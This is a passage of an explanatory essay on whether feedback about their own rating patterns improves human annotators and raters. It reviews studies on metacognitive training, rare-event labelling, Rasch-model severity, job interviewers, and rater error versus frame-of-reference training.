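Confidence can also depend on the setting, even when people get feedback. *Deciding for others alters metacognition leading to responsibility aversion* found that people were less confident when their decisions affected a group, although they were just as accurate. The researchers gave 108 people feedback on every trial and a summary after every ten, which should have shown them that they were equally accurate in both settings. Confidence was higher than in an earlier experiment without feedback, but the gap between the two settings remained.

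### Learning which answers are wrong

An annotator who could pick out her own mistakes would be more useful to a company than one whose average confidence was right. If Ines could identify most of her 14 wrong choices, a second annotator could redo them. Psychologists call this kind of self-monitoring metacognition, and the results of two studies conflict on whether feedback can train it.

In *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues (2019) trained 61 online workers over eight sessions. On each trial the workers chose the brighter of two images and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. Every 27 trials, 29 of the workers received points for how well their confidence had matched their accuracy, and the other 32 received points for the difficulty level they had reached. The software kept adjusting the difficulty so that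 everyone got about 75% right, so nobody could appear better calibrated just by getting better at the task.

Calibration improved in the first group and declined in the second. The improvement extended to a memory task the workers had not trained on. Carpenter and colleagues also measured metacognitive efficiency, which compares how well a person's confidence separates right from wrong answers with the best separation that person's d′ would allow. Efficiency rose only in the first group.

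Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2022), in *Metacognitive Improvement*, noticed two problems. First, workers could not earn points in the opening session, which served as the baseline, and rewards can raise confidence by themselves. Second, the scoring rule treated the four confidence ratings as 0%, 33%, 67% and 100% chances of being right. With two options, a pure guess is right half the time, so an honest rating should rarely fall below 50%. A worker with 75% accuracy would earn 0.64 of a possible 1 by always answering 2, and 0.81 by always answering 3. Workers could therefore raise their scores by giving higher ratings, without learning anything about which answers were wrong.

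The original data fit this explanation fairly well. Confidence jumped at the start of training, and efficiency rose between the baseline and the first training session. After that, the change in efficiency did not differ reliably between the two groups. Carpenter and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. In their simulations, a general rise in confidence improved calibration but lowered efficiency, so it could not explain why efficiency had gone up. Rouy and colleagues answer that people may apply a scale more consistently when they use only its top half, which could raise measured efficiency without new self-knowledge.

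They then ran the training again with rewards in every session and a scoring rule that started at 50%. Efficiency did not improve relative to the original control group, and the data were about six times more likely if the training had no effect than if it had one. But only 18 of the 69 people who began were left in the analysis. The comparison group also came from the earlier study, and the new group may have started with higher efficiency, which would have left less room for gains. The replication makes the 2019 result doubtful without ruling it out. In both studies, people quickly changed how confident they said they were when points depended on it.

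### Labelling rare events

Annotators miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, and they raise fewer false alarms. Researchers have found this prevalence effect among radiologists and airport baggage screeners, and it could also affect people who search chatbot answers for dangerous content.

Some lean towards "no" is sensible in these tasks. Suppose only 20% of the answers Ines checks are harmful and she keeps the threshold from the earlier example. She judges 84% of answers correctly. If a report card persuaded her to move to the midpoint, she would catch 78% of the harmful answers instead of 60%, but her overall accuracy would fall to 78% because she would wrongly flag more harmless ones. Whether she should move depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and the company has to decide that before telling her she has a bias.

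Asking several people to label each item is the usual safeguard, but it can fail when most of them make the same error. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed an experiment in which students looked for blast cells, which are cancerous, among images of white blood cells. When 10% of the images showed blasts, students missed 51% of the blasts on average, and majority votes of seven students missed even more. Voting makes an error more frequent when each annotator is more likely than not to make it. For example, if each of seven independent annotators has a 60% chance of missing an item, the majority will miss it 71% of the time.

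Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, an app where users compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. Workers got no feedback on two-thirds of the images, and 20% of those showed blasts. The remaining third had known answers, and workers saw the right answer after labelling each one. For some workers 20% of these images showed blasts, and for others 50% did. Some workers answered yes or no, while others gave a probability.

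When 20% of the feedback images showed blasts, individual workers missed roughly 35–40% of the blasts among the other images and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the images without blasts. When half of the feedback images showed blasts, workers missed fewer but raised more false alarms, so the two error rates were closer. Image-recognition models trained on the labels showed the same shift. Asking workers for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers also helped once the researchers averaged nine workers' answers, because a worker who suspected a blast but would have answered "no" could answer "40%" instead.

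Workers in this experiment received feedback on individual items and may not have learned anything about their own habits. Changing the known-answer items also raised the share of blasts among all the images workers saw from 20% to 30%. Prizes depended only on the known-answer items, so workers competing for money had good reason to act as if half the images showed blasts. The experiment shows that a company can shift its annotators' response bias without mentioning it, but it can't separate the effect of the feedback from those of the images and the prizes.

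The researchers also tried correcting the probabilities with software. They used the known-answer items to fit two numbers, α and β, in this formula:

corrected log-odds = α · stated log-odds + β

The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). Changing β shifts all of a person's probabilities up or down, and changing α makes them more or less extreme. When the feedback contained 20% blasts, correcting each worker separately raised the individual miss rate to about 58%. Epping and colleagues suggest that there were too few known-answer items per worker and that the method overcorrects when positives are rare.

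Better calibration could also raise the miss rate on its own. If one image in five shows a blast, a well-calibrated probability for a somewhat suspicious image might be 40%, which a 50% cutoff would count as a "no". But when nine workers each see some sign of a blast, their judgments together are stronger evidence than any one alone. After the separate corrections, about three-quarters of the images with an average probability between 29% and 43% showed blasts.

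Applying the formula again to the averages lowered the miss rate to about 9%, with a false alarm rate of around 3%. The combined yes-or-no labels from workers with the same feedback had a miss rate of 28%. A company that coached every annotator into perfect calibration could therefore still have too many misses unless it also corrected the combined labels.

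## Showing raters how strict or lenient they are

Ines gives an average score of 2.9, while her typical colleague gives 3.4. She could close that gap by scoring everything half a point higher, without reading any answer differently. In studies of language examiners and job interviewers, showing raters gaps like this usually brought their averages closer together. The change was often small, though, and some of it would have happened without feedback. Few of the studies could test whether the scores also became more accurate.

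### Separating a strict rater from a weak batch

The comparison on Ines's card is fair because all thirty colleagues judged the same 200 pairs. Companies rarely pay for that much overlap. When each annotator judges a different batch, a low average can mean a strict annotator or a batch of poor answers, and a card based on averages alone could lead a fair annotator to become too lenient.

A small overlap is enough to separate the two. Suppose Ines and a colleague, Omar, mark answers as acceptable or unacceptable. Each judges a separate batch, and both judge one shared batch. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose all the answers within a batch are equally good.

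| Share marked acceptable | Own batch | Shared batch |
|---|---|---|
| Ines | 50% | 62% |
| Omar | 73% | 73% |

Ines accepted 50% of her own batch and Omar accepted 73% of his, so she looks stricter by 23 percentage points. In log-odds, the scale that Epping's team used to correct probabilities, 50% is 0, 62% is about 0.5 and 73% is about 1, so the gap is about 1. Any difference on the shared batch must come from the judges, and there Ines is stricter than Omar by 0.5. Omar would have rated her own batch 0.5 higher than she did, accepting 62% of it. He accepted 73% of his own, so her batch was weaker by the other 0.5. Half of the gap therefore comes from her severity and half from the answers they happened to get. If they had both accepted 73% of the shared answers, she would be no stricter than he is.

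Language testers make this separation with the many-facet Rasch model, which can handle dozens of raters and scores with more than two levels. The basic model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, predicts whether someone will answer a test question correctly from the person's ability and the question's difficulty. The many-facet version adds the rater. Sundqvist, Sandlund and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Rater Training on the Assessment of L2 English Oral Proficiency*, write it like this, apart from some subscripts:

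log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = B − D − C − Fₖ

- Pₖ is the probability that the rater gives a performance the score k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the score one step lower.
- B is the ability of the person who gave the performance. For a chatbot's answer, it would be the answer's quality.
- D is the difficulty of the item or criterion. Raters may give lower marks for grammar than for content, for example.
- C is the rater's severity.
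- Fₖ is the difficulty of the step from k − 1 to k. It is high if raters seldom give the higher of the two scores.

All of these are in log-odds units, or logits. If one rater is a logit stricter than another, the stricter rater accepts 50% of the time where the other accepts 73%, and 88% of the time where the other accepts 95%. The same severity therefore lowers the acceptance rate more for middling work than for excellent work, and a raw average can't account for that. Software estimates the values of B, D, C and F that best reproduce all the scores together. It can do this only if shared items connect the raters, directly or through other raters.

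This model measures each rater's severity relative to the other raters. The software normally sets the average rater's severity to zero, so if the whole group is too strict, nobody will appear strict. Detecting shared strictness requires items with trusted scores.

Raters still differ greatly in severity after training. *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments* (Eckes, 2005) analyzed a German examination for foreign applicants to universities. Twenty-nine trained and licensed raters scored the writing of 1,359 people, with two raters for each person. The strictest and most lenient raters were 4.26 logits apart, about a third of the range of ability among the test takers. If the most lenient rater gave a borderline essay the higher of two neighboring scores 89% of the time, the strictest would do so 11% of the time. Yet most raters applied their own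 standards fairly consistently.

Eckes quotes the language tester Tim McNamara, who advises training raters to be consistent with themselves, accepting that some are stricter than others, and adjusting the scores to compensate. With this approach, there is little reason to show raters their severity, and doing so could even make the adjustment less accurate, because it assumes that each rater's severity stays constant. If Ines sees her card halfway through a project and becomes more lenient, an adjustment based on her earlier scores will overcorrect her later ones.

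### Misfit

Once the model has estimated everyone's severity, it gives an expected score for every judgment. Raters show misfit when their actual scores depart from the expected ones by more than the model allows for chance. The usual measure is infit:

infit = sum of (actual − expected)² / sum of the variances the model predicts

A rater who varies about as much as the model predicts has an infit near 1. Suppose that, allowing for the rater's severity, the model expects scores of 2, 3, 3 and 4 on four answers, each with a variance of 0.5, for a total variance of 2. A rater who gives 2, 3, 4 and 3 has squared differences from the expected scores that add up to 2, so the infit is 2 / 2 = 1. A rater who gives 4, 3, 2 and 3, with the highest score going to the worst answer, has squared differences that add up to 6, so the infit is 6 / 2 = 3. Both raters average 3, so a card showing only their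 averages would make them look identical.

Infit can also be too low, for instance when a rater uses only one or two points of the scale and is more predictable than a real judge should be. Sundqvist and colleagues treat values from 0.4 to 1.2 as acceptable.

A rater with a high infit may still be right. The expected scores come largely from other raters' scores, so someone who spots a factual error that everyone else missed will fit badly too. Infit is also harder to act on than severity. A strict rater can raise every score, much as Ines could lower her threshold for flagging harmful answers. A rater with an infit of 3 learns only that some scores were surprising, and would have to see which ones.

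### Feedback to language examiners

One of the earliest experiments, *Exploring bias analysis as a tool for improving rater consistency* (Wigglesworth, 1993), used the Rasch model to find where each examiner was unusually strict or lenient, for example on one criterion or on one of two versions of a speaking test. The examiners saw their own results and then rated another round of tests. Their biases became smaller, but a group training session they attended in between may have caused some of the improvement.

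Huang and Chen (2022), in *Individualized feedback to raters in language assessment*, randomly assigned 93 native Chinese speakers who had never rated before to receive individual feedback twice, once or not at all. Raters in both feedback groups ended up less extreme in their severity or leniency than those who received no feedback. Misfit also fell, and it was lower after two rounds of feedback than after one.

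The results on how long this lasted are harder to interpret. The group with two rounds of feedback kept its reduction in severity and leniency, while the group with one round kept its reduction in misfit. There is no obvious reason why a second round would help the reduction in severity and leniency last but not the reduction in misfit. The groups averaged 31 people, so the difference may be due to chance. The main result is more reliable, because random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differed much at the start. It applies most directly to new annotators, who haven't yet settled into their own standard.

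Results for working examiners are less consistent. Sundqvist and colleagues cite a 2005 study in which Elder, Knoch, Barkhuizen and von Randow found positive outcomes of rater training. Elder, Barkhuizen and colleagues (2007) were more cautious in *Evaluating rater responses to an online training program for L2 writing assessment*. Raters trained themselves with an online program and varied considerably in how receptive they were to it. In *Re-training writing raters online*, Knoch and colleagues (2007) compared online with face-to-face training and found that both brought raters' severity closer together, the online version perhaps slightly more. Both groups had rated consistently before the training, and the face-to-face group varied slightly more afterwards. Comparing two kinds of training doesn't show how much either improves on continuing to rate without retraining.

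These programs included more than a summary of a rater's habits, so they are only indirect evidence about the effect of such a summary. They suggest that raters can improve on average even when some of them do not change. Sundqvist and colleagues also cite a 1998 study by Weigle, which found that training was better at making raters predictable than at making them agree with each other.

### Eleven Swedish teachers

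Sundqvist's team saw something similar when they gave individual feedback to eleven primary school teachers. In Sweden, teachers grade their own pupils' national English speaking tests, so a child's grade can depend on how strict the teacher is. In June, the teachers each graded ten recorded performances from F to A. They then received an email with a chart of everyone's average grades, the official benchmark grades, and a count of how many of the six grades they had used.

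At a training day in August, the teachers learned to call strict graders hawks, lenient ones doves, and those close to the benchmarks blackbirds. In small groups, they told one another which kind they were and how they planned to use that knowledge. They practiced on more recordings, and in September they graded another ten performances.

| | June | September |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency in ranking pupils (1 is perfect) | 0.58 | 0.83 |
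| Identical grades | 36.0% | 39.5% |
| Spread of severity, in logits | 0.78 | 1.34 |
| Group's average compared with benchmarks | 0.4 of a grade too strict | 0.2 too lenient |

The teachers agreed much more about which pupils were stronger, but they disagreed more about how high the grades should be. Three who had been stricter than average in June were more lenient than average in September, and at least two clearly lenient teachers became stricter than average. This looks like overcorrection. A teacher who learns that she is strict knows to grade more leniently, but she can easily go too far, especially when other strict teachers are doing the same. Sundqvist and colleagues acknowledge that the teachers may have changed too much, and that their study design could not determine whether they had.

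The study was small, had no comparison group, and used mostly different recordings on the two days. The September performances also varied more in quality (their benchmark grades had a standard deviation of 1.5, against 1.3 in June), which makes it easier to rank pupils consistently. That alone could have raised the consistency figure from 0.58 to about 0.66, which is only part of the gain. The growing differences in severity are harder to dismiss, since several teachers moved by well over a logit and the margin of error on each estimate was around 0.3 to 0.4.

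The way such feedback presents severity may encourage raters to overcorrect. *Rater Feedback* (Sundqvist and Sandlund, 2024) provides a template for similar reports, with a chart that sorts raters from most severe to most lenient. Someone will always appear as the most severe, even in a group whose averages barely differ. A rater would learn more from the size of the gap between averages and its margin of error than from a place in the ranking.

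### Regression to the mean

An interviewer's average rating for the year depends partly on how lenient they are and partly on luck, such as how many strong candidates they happened to meet. The interviewers with the highest averages were probably both lenient and lucky. Since the luck probably won't repeat, their averages will tend to fall the following year even without feedback. The lowest averages will tend to rise for the same reason. This is called regression to the mean, and it is easily mistaken for an effect of feedback.

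The size of the effect depends on r, the correlation between people's averages in the two years:

expected later average = later group average + r × (earlier average − earlier group average)

If r is 1, everyone keeps their place and there is no regression to the mean. If r is 0.72, someone who was 0.18 above the group mean one year will, on average, be 0.13 above it the next.

The same thing happens with misfit. Guven, Jirau-Rosaly and Kleinheksel (2026), in *Integrating Psychometrics Into Rater Training*, gave medical faculty individual profiles of their severity and fit after a practice round of scoring students' clinical skills. Several raters with misfit in practice fitted the model well in the real test, but one continued to fit badly and two others developed misfit. Guven and colleagues conclude that feedback helped some people and not others, but chance would also make some of the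 worst results improve and some good ones get worse, whether or not anyone read their profile.

A randomly chosen group without feedback solves this problem, because its extreme members also regress toward the mean. Regression therefore can't explain why Huang and Chen's feedback groups did better than their control group. The largest field study of severity feedback had no such group and had to account for regression by calculation.

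### Four years of job interviews

Hartwell and Campion (2016), in *Getting on the Same Page*, followed 118 interviewers at a large organization through more than 20,000 interviews over four and a half years. The interviewers were late-career or recently retired employees, most with 20 to 30 years at the organization. They asked every candidate the same questions, scored the answers on a seven-point scale with written examples for different levels, and received 12 hours of training every September. Two interviewers rated each candidate.

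Once a year, managers emailed each interviewer a spreadsheet with every interviewer's average rating and the group average. Random codes replaced the names, so interviewers could find their own averages but could not easily identify their colleagues. Managers could identify everyone, but no bonus or penalty depended on the figures. The feedback was almost purely normative and included no advice on how to respond to it.

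Forty-five interviewers worked both before and after the first report. The table compares an average interviewer with one who was one standard deviation more lenient and one who was one standard deviation more severe. It also shows the average that regression to the mean would predict for each of them after the report, based on the observed correlation of 0.72 between interviewers' averages before and after.

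| | Before | Expected from regression alone | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 5.52 | 5.47 | 5.44 |
| Middle | 5.36 | 5.34 | 5.34 |
| Severe | 5.20 | 5.21 | 5.23 |

Lenient interviewers moved by 0.08 of a point, of which regression to the mean would explain 0.05. Severe interviewers moved by 0.03, of which regression would explain 0.01. Hartwell and Campion conclude that the feedback had an effect beyond regression. They call the check conservative because, if the feedback changed some interviewers' standing in the group, it would have lowered the correlation, and the estimate of regression would then include some of the feedback's effect.

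The remainder is still tiny, two or three hundredths of a point on a seven-point scale, and they did not test whether it could be chance. It arises because the interviewers' averages moved closer together, with their standard deviation falling from 0.18 to 0.12. The formula assumes that this spread stays the same, as it would if luck only changed who was strict and who was lenient. The spread could also have narrowed a little because some interviewers left and others joined, and because those who stayed did more interviews after the report (110 on average, up from 73), which makes an average steadier. But the extra interviews can't explain much of the narrowing, because even with 73 interviews, the luck of which candidates someone met would typically move their average by only about 0.05.

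Most of the change each year came in the six months between the reports in March and the annual training in September, which makes it less likely that interviewers were responding to the training. A recession also occurred during the study, but the organization screened applicants before the interview and hired roughly the same share of them throughout.

Lenient interviewers changed more than severe ones, but the difference was only marginally significant, and the reason for it is uncertain. Hartwell and Campion think lenient interviewers felt more accountable, because everyone can see a bad hire, while nobody finds out how a rejected candidate would have done. Almost all of the interviewers also averaged well above 4, the middle of the scale, so even the "severe" ones may not have thought of themselves as severe. An annotator like Ines might not feel the same pressure, since harsh and generous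 scores usually have no visible consequences.

### What happened in later rounds

The second and third reports added averages from earlier years and an average over all the years. The two interviewers who saw each candidate agreed more closely after the first report, and some of that improvement lasted.

| | Before | After first report | After second | After third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 5.34 | 5.34 | 5.26 | 5.24 |
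| Average gap between the two interviewers | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Correlation between the two interviewers | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Variance of each interviewer's own ratings | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

(The two middle rows include only interviewers who worked in all four periods. The others include everyone who was active at the time.)

Most of the improvement in agreement followed the first report, and later changes in the gap were too small to distinguish from chance. Agreement was high even at the start, partly because interviewers had to discuss any ratings that differed by two points or more before recording them.

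An interviewer's position in the first report explained 19% of the differences in how interviewers' averages changed over the following year. After the second and third reports, the combined average explained 6% and 11%, and the most recent year's average had no reliable relation to later changes. Interviewers apparently paid more attention to their long-run record than to their latest figures. The feedback was also late, arriving by email about five months after data collection ended. *Rater Training for Scoring Rubrics* cites Knoch's 2011 research in advising that raters get feedback immediately after rating. An annotation platform could easily do this, but a card based on one day's work would be far noisier than a yearly one.

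A separate test across all four periods found no sign that the changes in interviewers' averages were tapering off, but only 24 people took part throughout, so the evidence for fading effects is mixed. For 26 interviewers, Hartwell and Campion could also correlate the averages from before the first report with those from after the third. The correlation was −0.15, so interviewers' leniency at the start no longer helped to predict their leniency at the end. Such a large change in who was lenient doesn't seem inevitable, since Eckes cites research on another assessment program in which differences in severity persisted for three years. But without a control group, it is impossible to say how much of the change the feedback caused.

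The last row of the table is the most worrying. Interviewers used more of the scale after the first report, but by the final period their ratings were less varied than before any feedback. Raters who want to look normal can give everyone a middling score, which makes their ratings less useful for telling candidates apart. Hartwell and Campion point out that the drop in variation may reflect changes in who was still interviewing. They also note that the spreadsheet showed only averages, so interviewers had no reason to watch their spread. Someone who wants an average of 5.3 can get it by giving every candidate a score close to 5.3. Rater error training, which teaches people to avoid suspicious-looking patterns in their scores, carries a similar risk.

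The group's average also fell by about 0.1 over the study. This would be expected if lenient interviewers respond to feedback more strongly than severe ones, and each new report would then give everyone a slightly lower average to aim for. The interviewers could keep agreeing more with each other while the group's standard moved away from where it started.

### Which candidates would have got the job

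Hartwell and Campion could not find out who was hired or how well they worked, so they could not directly measure whether the ratings had become more accurate and ran a simulation instead. They simulated 100 interviewers conducting 9,576 interviews in total, and gave each candidate a later job performance score. These scores correlated 0.41 with the interview ratings, a correlation known as the validity of the ratings. They then gave each interviewer a fixed error, added to all of that interviewer's ratings, which made some interviewers more lenient and others more severe. The errors had a standard deviation of 0.06 points, to match how much interviewers had changed after the first report.

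Validity stayed at 0.41. Candidates' ratings differed from one another by about half a point, so errors of a few hundredths barely changed their overall order. Near a cutoff, however, an error that small can change who gets the job.

| Share of candidates hired | Hires who differed because of the errors |
|---|---|
| Top 5% | 9% |
| Top 10% | 9% |
| Top 25% | 6% |
| Top 50% | 4% |

With errors three times as large, which Hartwell and Campion consider more typical of loosely structured interviews, validity fell only to 0.39.

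The result for validity was the same in real data. In three earlier studies, researchers knew how well the people hired had later performed, and each interviewer had seen enough candidates for a reliable average. Putting every interviewer's ratings on a common scale removes differences in severity more completely than feedback could. Doing so left validity practically unchanged in two of the studies, and in the third validity rose by 0.02, which could easily be chance.

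For candidates, severity is mainly a problem of fairness, because the outcome can depend on who interviewed them. A company that trains a model only on answers scored 4 or higher has a similar cutoff, and Ines would exclude some good answers by scoring half a point too low. Showing her the gap might let more of them in. But if she and her colleagues had scored different answers, the company would first need them to score enough of the same ones to know that the gap came from her severity and not from the answers.

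## When correcting a visible pattern lowers accuracy

An interviewer can raise their average by adding a little to every score, but an annotator who marks answers pass or fail can change their pass rate only by changing particular labels. The annotator can't tell from the pass rate which labels are wrong.

### The arithmetic of overcorrection

Suppose Omar, Ines's more lenient colleague, judges 100 answers, of which 58 are acceptable. He passes 60, and 56 of those deserve it, so he wrongly passes four answers and wrongly fails two, for a total of six errors. He then reads on his report card that his colleagues pass 50%, decides to be stricter, and changes ten of his passes to fails. Even if those ten include all four wrong passes, the other six were correct, so he now wrongly fails eight answers.

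That is the best case. If he chose the ten at random, he would probably catch one wrong pass at most. The general rule is:

change in errors = passes dropped − 2 × wrong passes among them

| | Errors at best | Errors if he picks at random |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps his 60 passes | 6 | 6 |
| Drops 2, to match the true total of 58 | 4 | about 8 |
| Drops 10, to match his colleagues' 50 | 8 | about 15 |

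Omar would do better than dropping passes at random, because he would drop the ones he felt least sure about. But his labels become more accurate only if more than half of the passes he drops are wrong, and only four of his 60 passes are. Even adjusting to match the true total could therefore make his labels worse. The colleagues' figure is also a poor target. Anyone who passes exactly 50 of these answers makes at least eight errors, which is more than Omar made before he changed anything.

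Overcorrection means changing one's judgments by more than the error, or changing them where there was no error. Omar did both when he changed ten labels, since he had passed only two answers too many overall and at least six of the ten labels were right before he changed them.

### Teaching raters to avoid halo and leniency

Employers ran something close to this experiment for decades. Supervisors who rate their staff tend to show leniency and halo, two patterns that look like mistakes. In halo, a single overall impression affects every score, so a likeable employee gets high marks for both punctuality and technical skill. Psychologists were writing about halo by 1920. In early work reviewed by Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980), Rugg studied Army ratings, blamed halo for the poor quality of any one rater's estimates, and recommended averaging the estimates of several raters. Researchers usually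 measure halo by how little a rater's scores for one employee vary, or by how strongly scores for different qualities correlate, neither of which requires knowing the right scores.

Rater error training teaches people to avoid these patterns. In the simplest version, from the 1940s, a trainer defined halo and leniency and told raters to avoid them. By 1975 Latham, Wexley and Pursell had built a workshop in which managers rated people on videotape and heard how prone they were to each error. The managers showed fewer errors than a group that had only discussed the errors, and the benefit seemed to last six months. But very few researchers had checked whether the ratings became more accurate.

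*The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training* (Stamoulis, 1990) describes a 1980 experiment in which Bernardin and Pence compared three groups of undergraduates. One group received rater error training. A second spent 45 minutes discussing the different parts of a job and examples of good, middling and poor performance in each. A third received no training. Bernardin and Pence measured accuracy as the average gap between a student's ratings and target scores from a separate group of raters. The students with error training gave lower scores and showed less halo, but they were less accurate than the untrained students. The group that discussed examples was more accurate than the error-trained group, but no more accurate than the untrained one.

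Bernardin and Pence concluded that the training had taught a new response set, a habit of giving lower and more scattered scores regardless of who was being rated. This does harm when the original pattern was partly true. Most of a workforce may deserve high ratings, because employers try to hire good people and some of the weak ones leave. Skills also tend to go together, so one person may deserve similar scores on several of them. The same could be true of chatbot answers. Suppose an answer deserves 4 out of 5 for each of correctness, clarity and tone, but an annotator who is wary of halo gives it 5, 4 and 3. This removes the halo and leaves the average unchanged, but makes two of the three scores wrong.

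Other studies mostly found no effect on accuracy. In 1975, Borman gave managers a short lecture on halo, and the halo in their ratings fell without any clear change in validity. *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (Borman, 1979) reported the same result for students who went through a much fuller program with videotaped practice. Heneman compared error training with observation training and a control group, and found no support for the differences he had predicted. He concluded that raters already want to be accurate and mainly lack skill. In 1988, however, Hedge and Kavanagh found that accuracy fell among university supervisors who had learned about rating errors.

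Some of this disagreement may come from how researchers measured accuracy. Bernardin and Pence's measure could detect the harm when training makes people too strict. Borman used the correlation between ratings and expert scores, which can't detect it because correlation doesn't depend on how high or low the ratings are overall.

Murphy and Balzer tested the assumption behind the training in *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy* (1989). They pooled ten studies with 1,096 raters and correlated measures of halo, leniency and narrow use of the scale with measures of accuracy. The average correlation was 0.05, so raters who showed these "errors" were about as accurate as those who did not. Depending on how a study scores leniency, a correlation can miss that very strict and very lenient raters are both inaccurate. Still, a company that used only these patterns to decide which annotators to correct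 would do little better than choosing at random.

### Correcting the pattern against teaching the standard

*A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs* (Pulakos, 1983) provides the clearest comparison. It randomly assigned 108 students to error training, accuracy training, both or neither. The students then watched six videotaped managers interview a difficult subordinate and rated each manager on five skills, from 1 to 7. Fourteen experts had supplied the correct scores.

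In error training, students rated two managers for practice, and the trainer wrote their ratings on a flipchart and pointed out errors such as halo and leniency. In accuracy training, students studied what high, average and low performance looked like on each skill, rated the same two managers, and discussed which behaviors justified which score.

| | Neither | Error training | Accuracy training | Both |
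|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of a manager's five scores | 0.95 | 1.30 | 0.90 | 1.18 |
| Average distance from experts' scores | 1.33 | 1.22 | 0.92 | 1.06 |
| Correlation with experts' scores | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.77 |

Untrained students showed a halo effect, in that their scores for different skills were more closely related than the experts' scores were. Error training largely removed it. The students then ranked the managers better on each skill, but their scores were not reliably closer to the experts'. Accuracy training brought the scores much closer but slightly reduced their spread, which a report card that tracked only halo would have recorded as a decline.

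Adding error training to accuracy training reduced the correlation with the experts' ratings from 0.84 to 0.77. The distance from the experts' ratings also grew, though that could be chance. Several students in the combined group said they had deliberately spread out their ratings to "avoid the errors" when they would have preferred to rate a manager more evenly. Pulakos suggests that they were watching their own ratings instead of the managers, but accuracy may also have fallen because they covered twice as much material in the same 90 minutes.

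Evidence from another combined course makes the lack of time look more important. In *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?*, Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud (2019) gave some raters a course that covered errors, observation, the qualities to rate and the standard for rating them, and gave others only part of it. Learning about errors improved raters' knowledge of biases, but the group that took the full course rated an employee's work most like the experts did. The evidence is weak because the first study had only 15 to 19 students per group, but it suggests that warnings about errors need not hurt the ratings of people who have also learned the standard.

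### Frame-of-reference training

Accuracy training like Pulakos's is now better known as frame-of-reference training, which Bernardin and Buckley proposed in 1981. Raters learn what each score means by practicing on examples for which the trainer already knows the correct scores. *Beyond rating accuracy* (Gorman, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical 45-minute session. The trainer reads out the definition of each quality and describes behavior at different levels of it. Trainees then rate a person on video and compare their ratings on a whiteboard, and the trainer explains which score the person should have received on each quality and why. In lens-model terms, trainees get task information and item-level feedback, but no summary of their own habits.

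Two meta-analyses found that this training makes raters more accurate. According to Rosales Sánchez's team, the gain was 0.83 standard deviations in *Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) and 0.50 in *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012). If accuracy follows a normal curve, the average trained rater would outperform about 80% of untrained raters on the first estimate and 69% on the second. The second deserves more weight because it draws on more than four times as many studies. *Rater training revisited* also found that the gain depended on how researchers defined accuracy. Woehr and Huffcutt's review indicates that the risk error training poses to accuracy depends on what the training emphasizes.

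It is less clear which part of the session improves accuracy. Some early researchers credited the standards and examples, but Stamoulis points out that in several of their experiments only the frame-of-reference group practiced and received feedback, and in some it also had a longer session. *Rater training* reports an experiment with a more demanding control group, in which practice ratings improved accuracy and feedback on them improved it further. The lessons about the standard made raters agree more with one another but did not improve accuracy beyond what the control group achieved.

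The training also has to match the way people rate. In a second experiment, described in *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats*, Pulakos (1984) had 144 students either judge how well managers performed or count how often certain behaviors occurred. Students who judged performance did best after learning what good and bad performance looked like. For those who counted behaviors, only training in spotting and counting them helped. An annotator who learns a standard for scoring single answers may therefore gain less when the task is to compare two.

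"Accuracy" in these experiments means closeness to the scores that certain people set as correct. Gorman and colleagues pooled four experiments with 471 students and found that training helped most in recognizing poor performance. But the students rated only two people, and the correct scores were the ones three experienced graduate students had agreed on. If the people who set the scores share a mistake, frame-of-reference training will teach it to the raters.

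Results with working examiners are weaker. Thampy, Callanan and colleagues (2026), in *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations*, reviewed 20 studies of people who examine medical students and other health professionals. Most efforts to align the examiners' standards used frame-of-reference methods. Some efforts made scoring modestly more accurate or reliable, while others changed little or only made examiners stricter. In one study from 1980, 18 examiners rated the same videos two months apart, and even those who had extensive training in between did not agree significantly better. When training helped, it seemed to help most with borderline performances. That would be useful for annotators who decide whether an answer is just good enough, but the review doesn't justify expecting a gain of half a standard deviation in ordinary practice.

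### When feedback lowers performance

Feedback can also lower performance on tasks very different from rating employees. In *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, Kluger and DeNisi combined 607 effect sizes from 23,663 observations. Feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, but more than a third of the interventions lowered it. Neither sampling error nor the difference between praise and criticism explained the declines.

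Kluger and DeNisi explain this by attention shifting from the task to the self, the same effect that could weaken Ines's card. Motivation falls between the two, so feedback that makes people think about their effort should work less well than feedback on task details, but better than feedback that makes them think about themselves. How the task itself affects the outcome is still poorly understood. Feedback should help most when the task is familiar, the feedback contains clues that help people learn, and nothing in it draws attention to the person.

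Omar's card does badly by these criteria. It shows him a gap to close, between 60% and 50%, but gives him no information about the answers. In a later account, Kluger and DeNisi also stress how people deal with gaps between feedback and a standard. Omar can close his gap without reading the answers any more carefully, and he could reasonably feel that he had improved. He could also lose accuracy without being distracted or hurt by the feedback, because changing his choices just to reach 50% would tend to make more of them wrong.

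The "a third" figure is a share of feedback interventions, not of people, and it covers many kinds of feedback and tasks, so it does not mean that pattern feedback would harm a third of annotators. But it does make it unsafe to assume that giving people information about their own work can do no harm.

### A warning is not a report card

Defenders of pattern feedback can reply that most error training, unlike pattern feedback, warned everyone about the same faults, including people who did not have them. A rater with sound standards who hears that raters are too lenient may start marking people down, much as the psychologists who knew the research on overconfidence became underconfident. Feedback on the rater's own judgments would at least show that there was nothing to fix.

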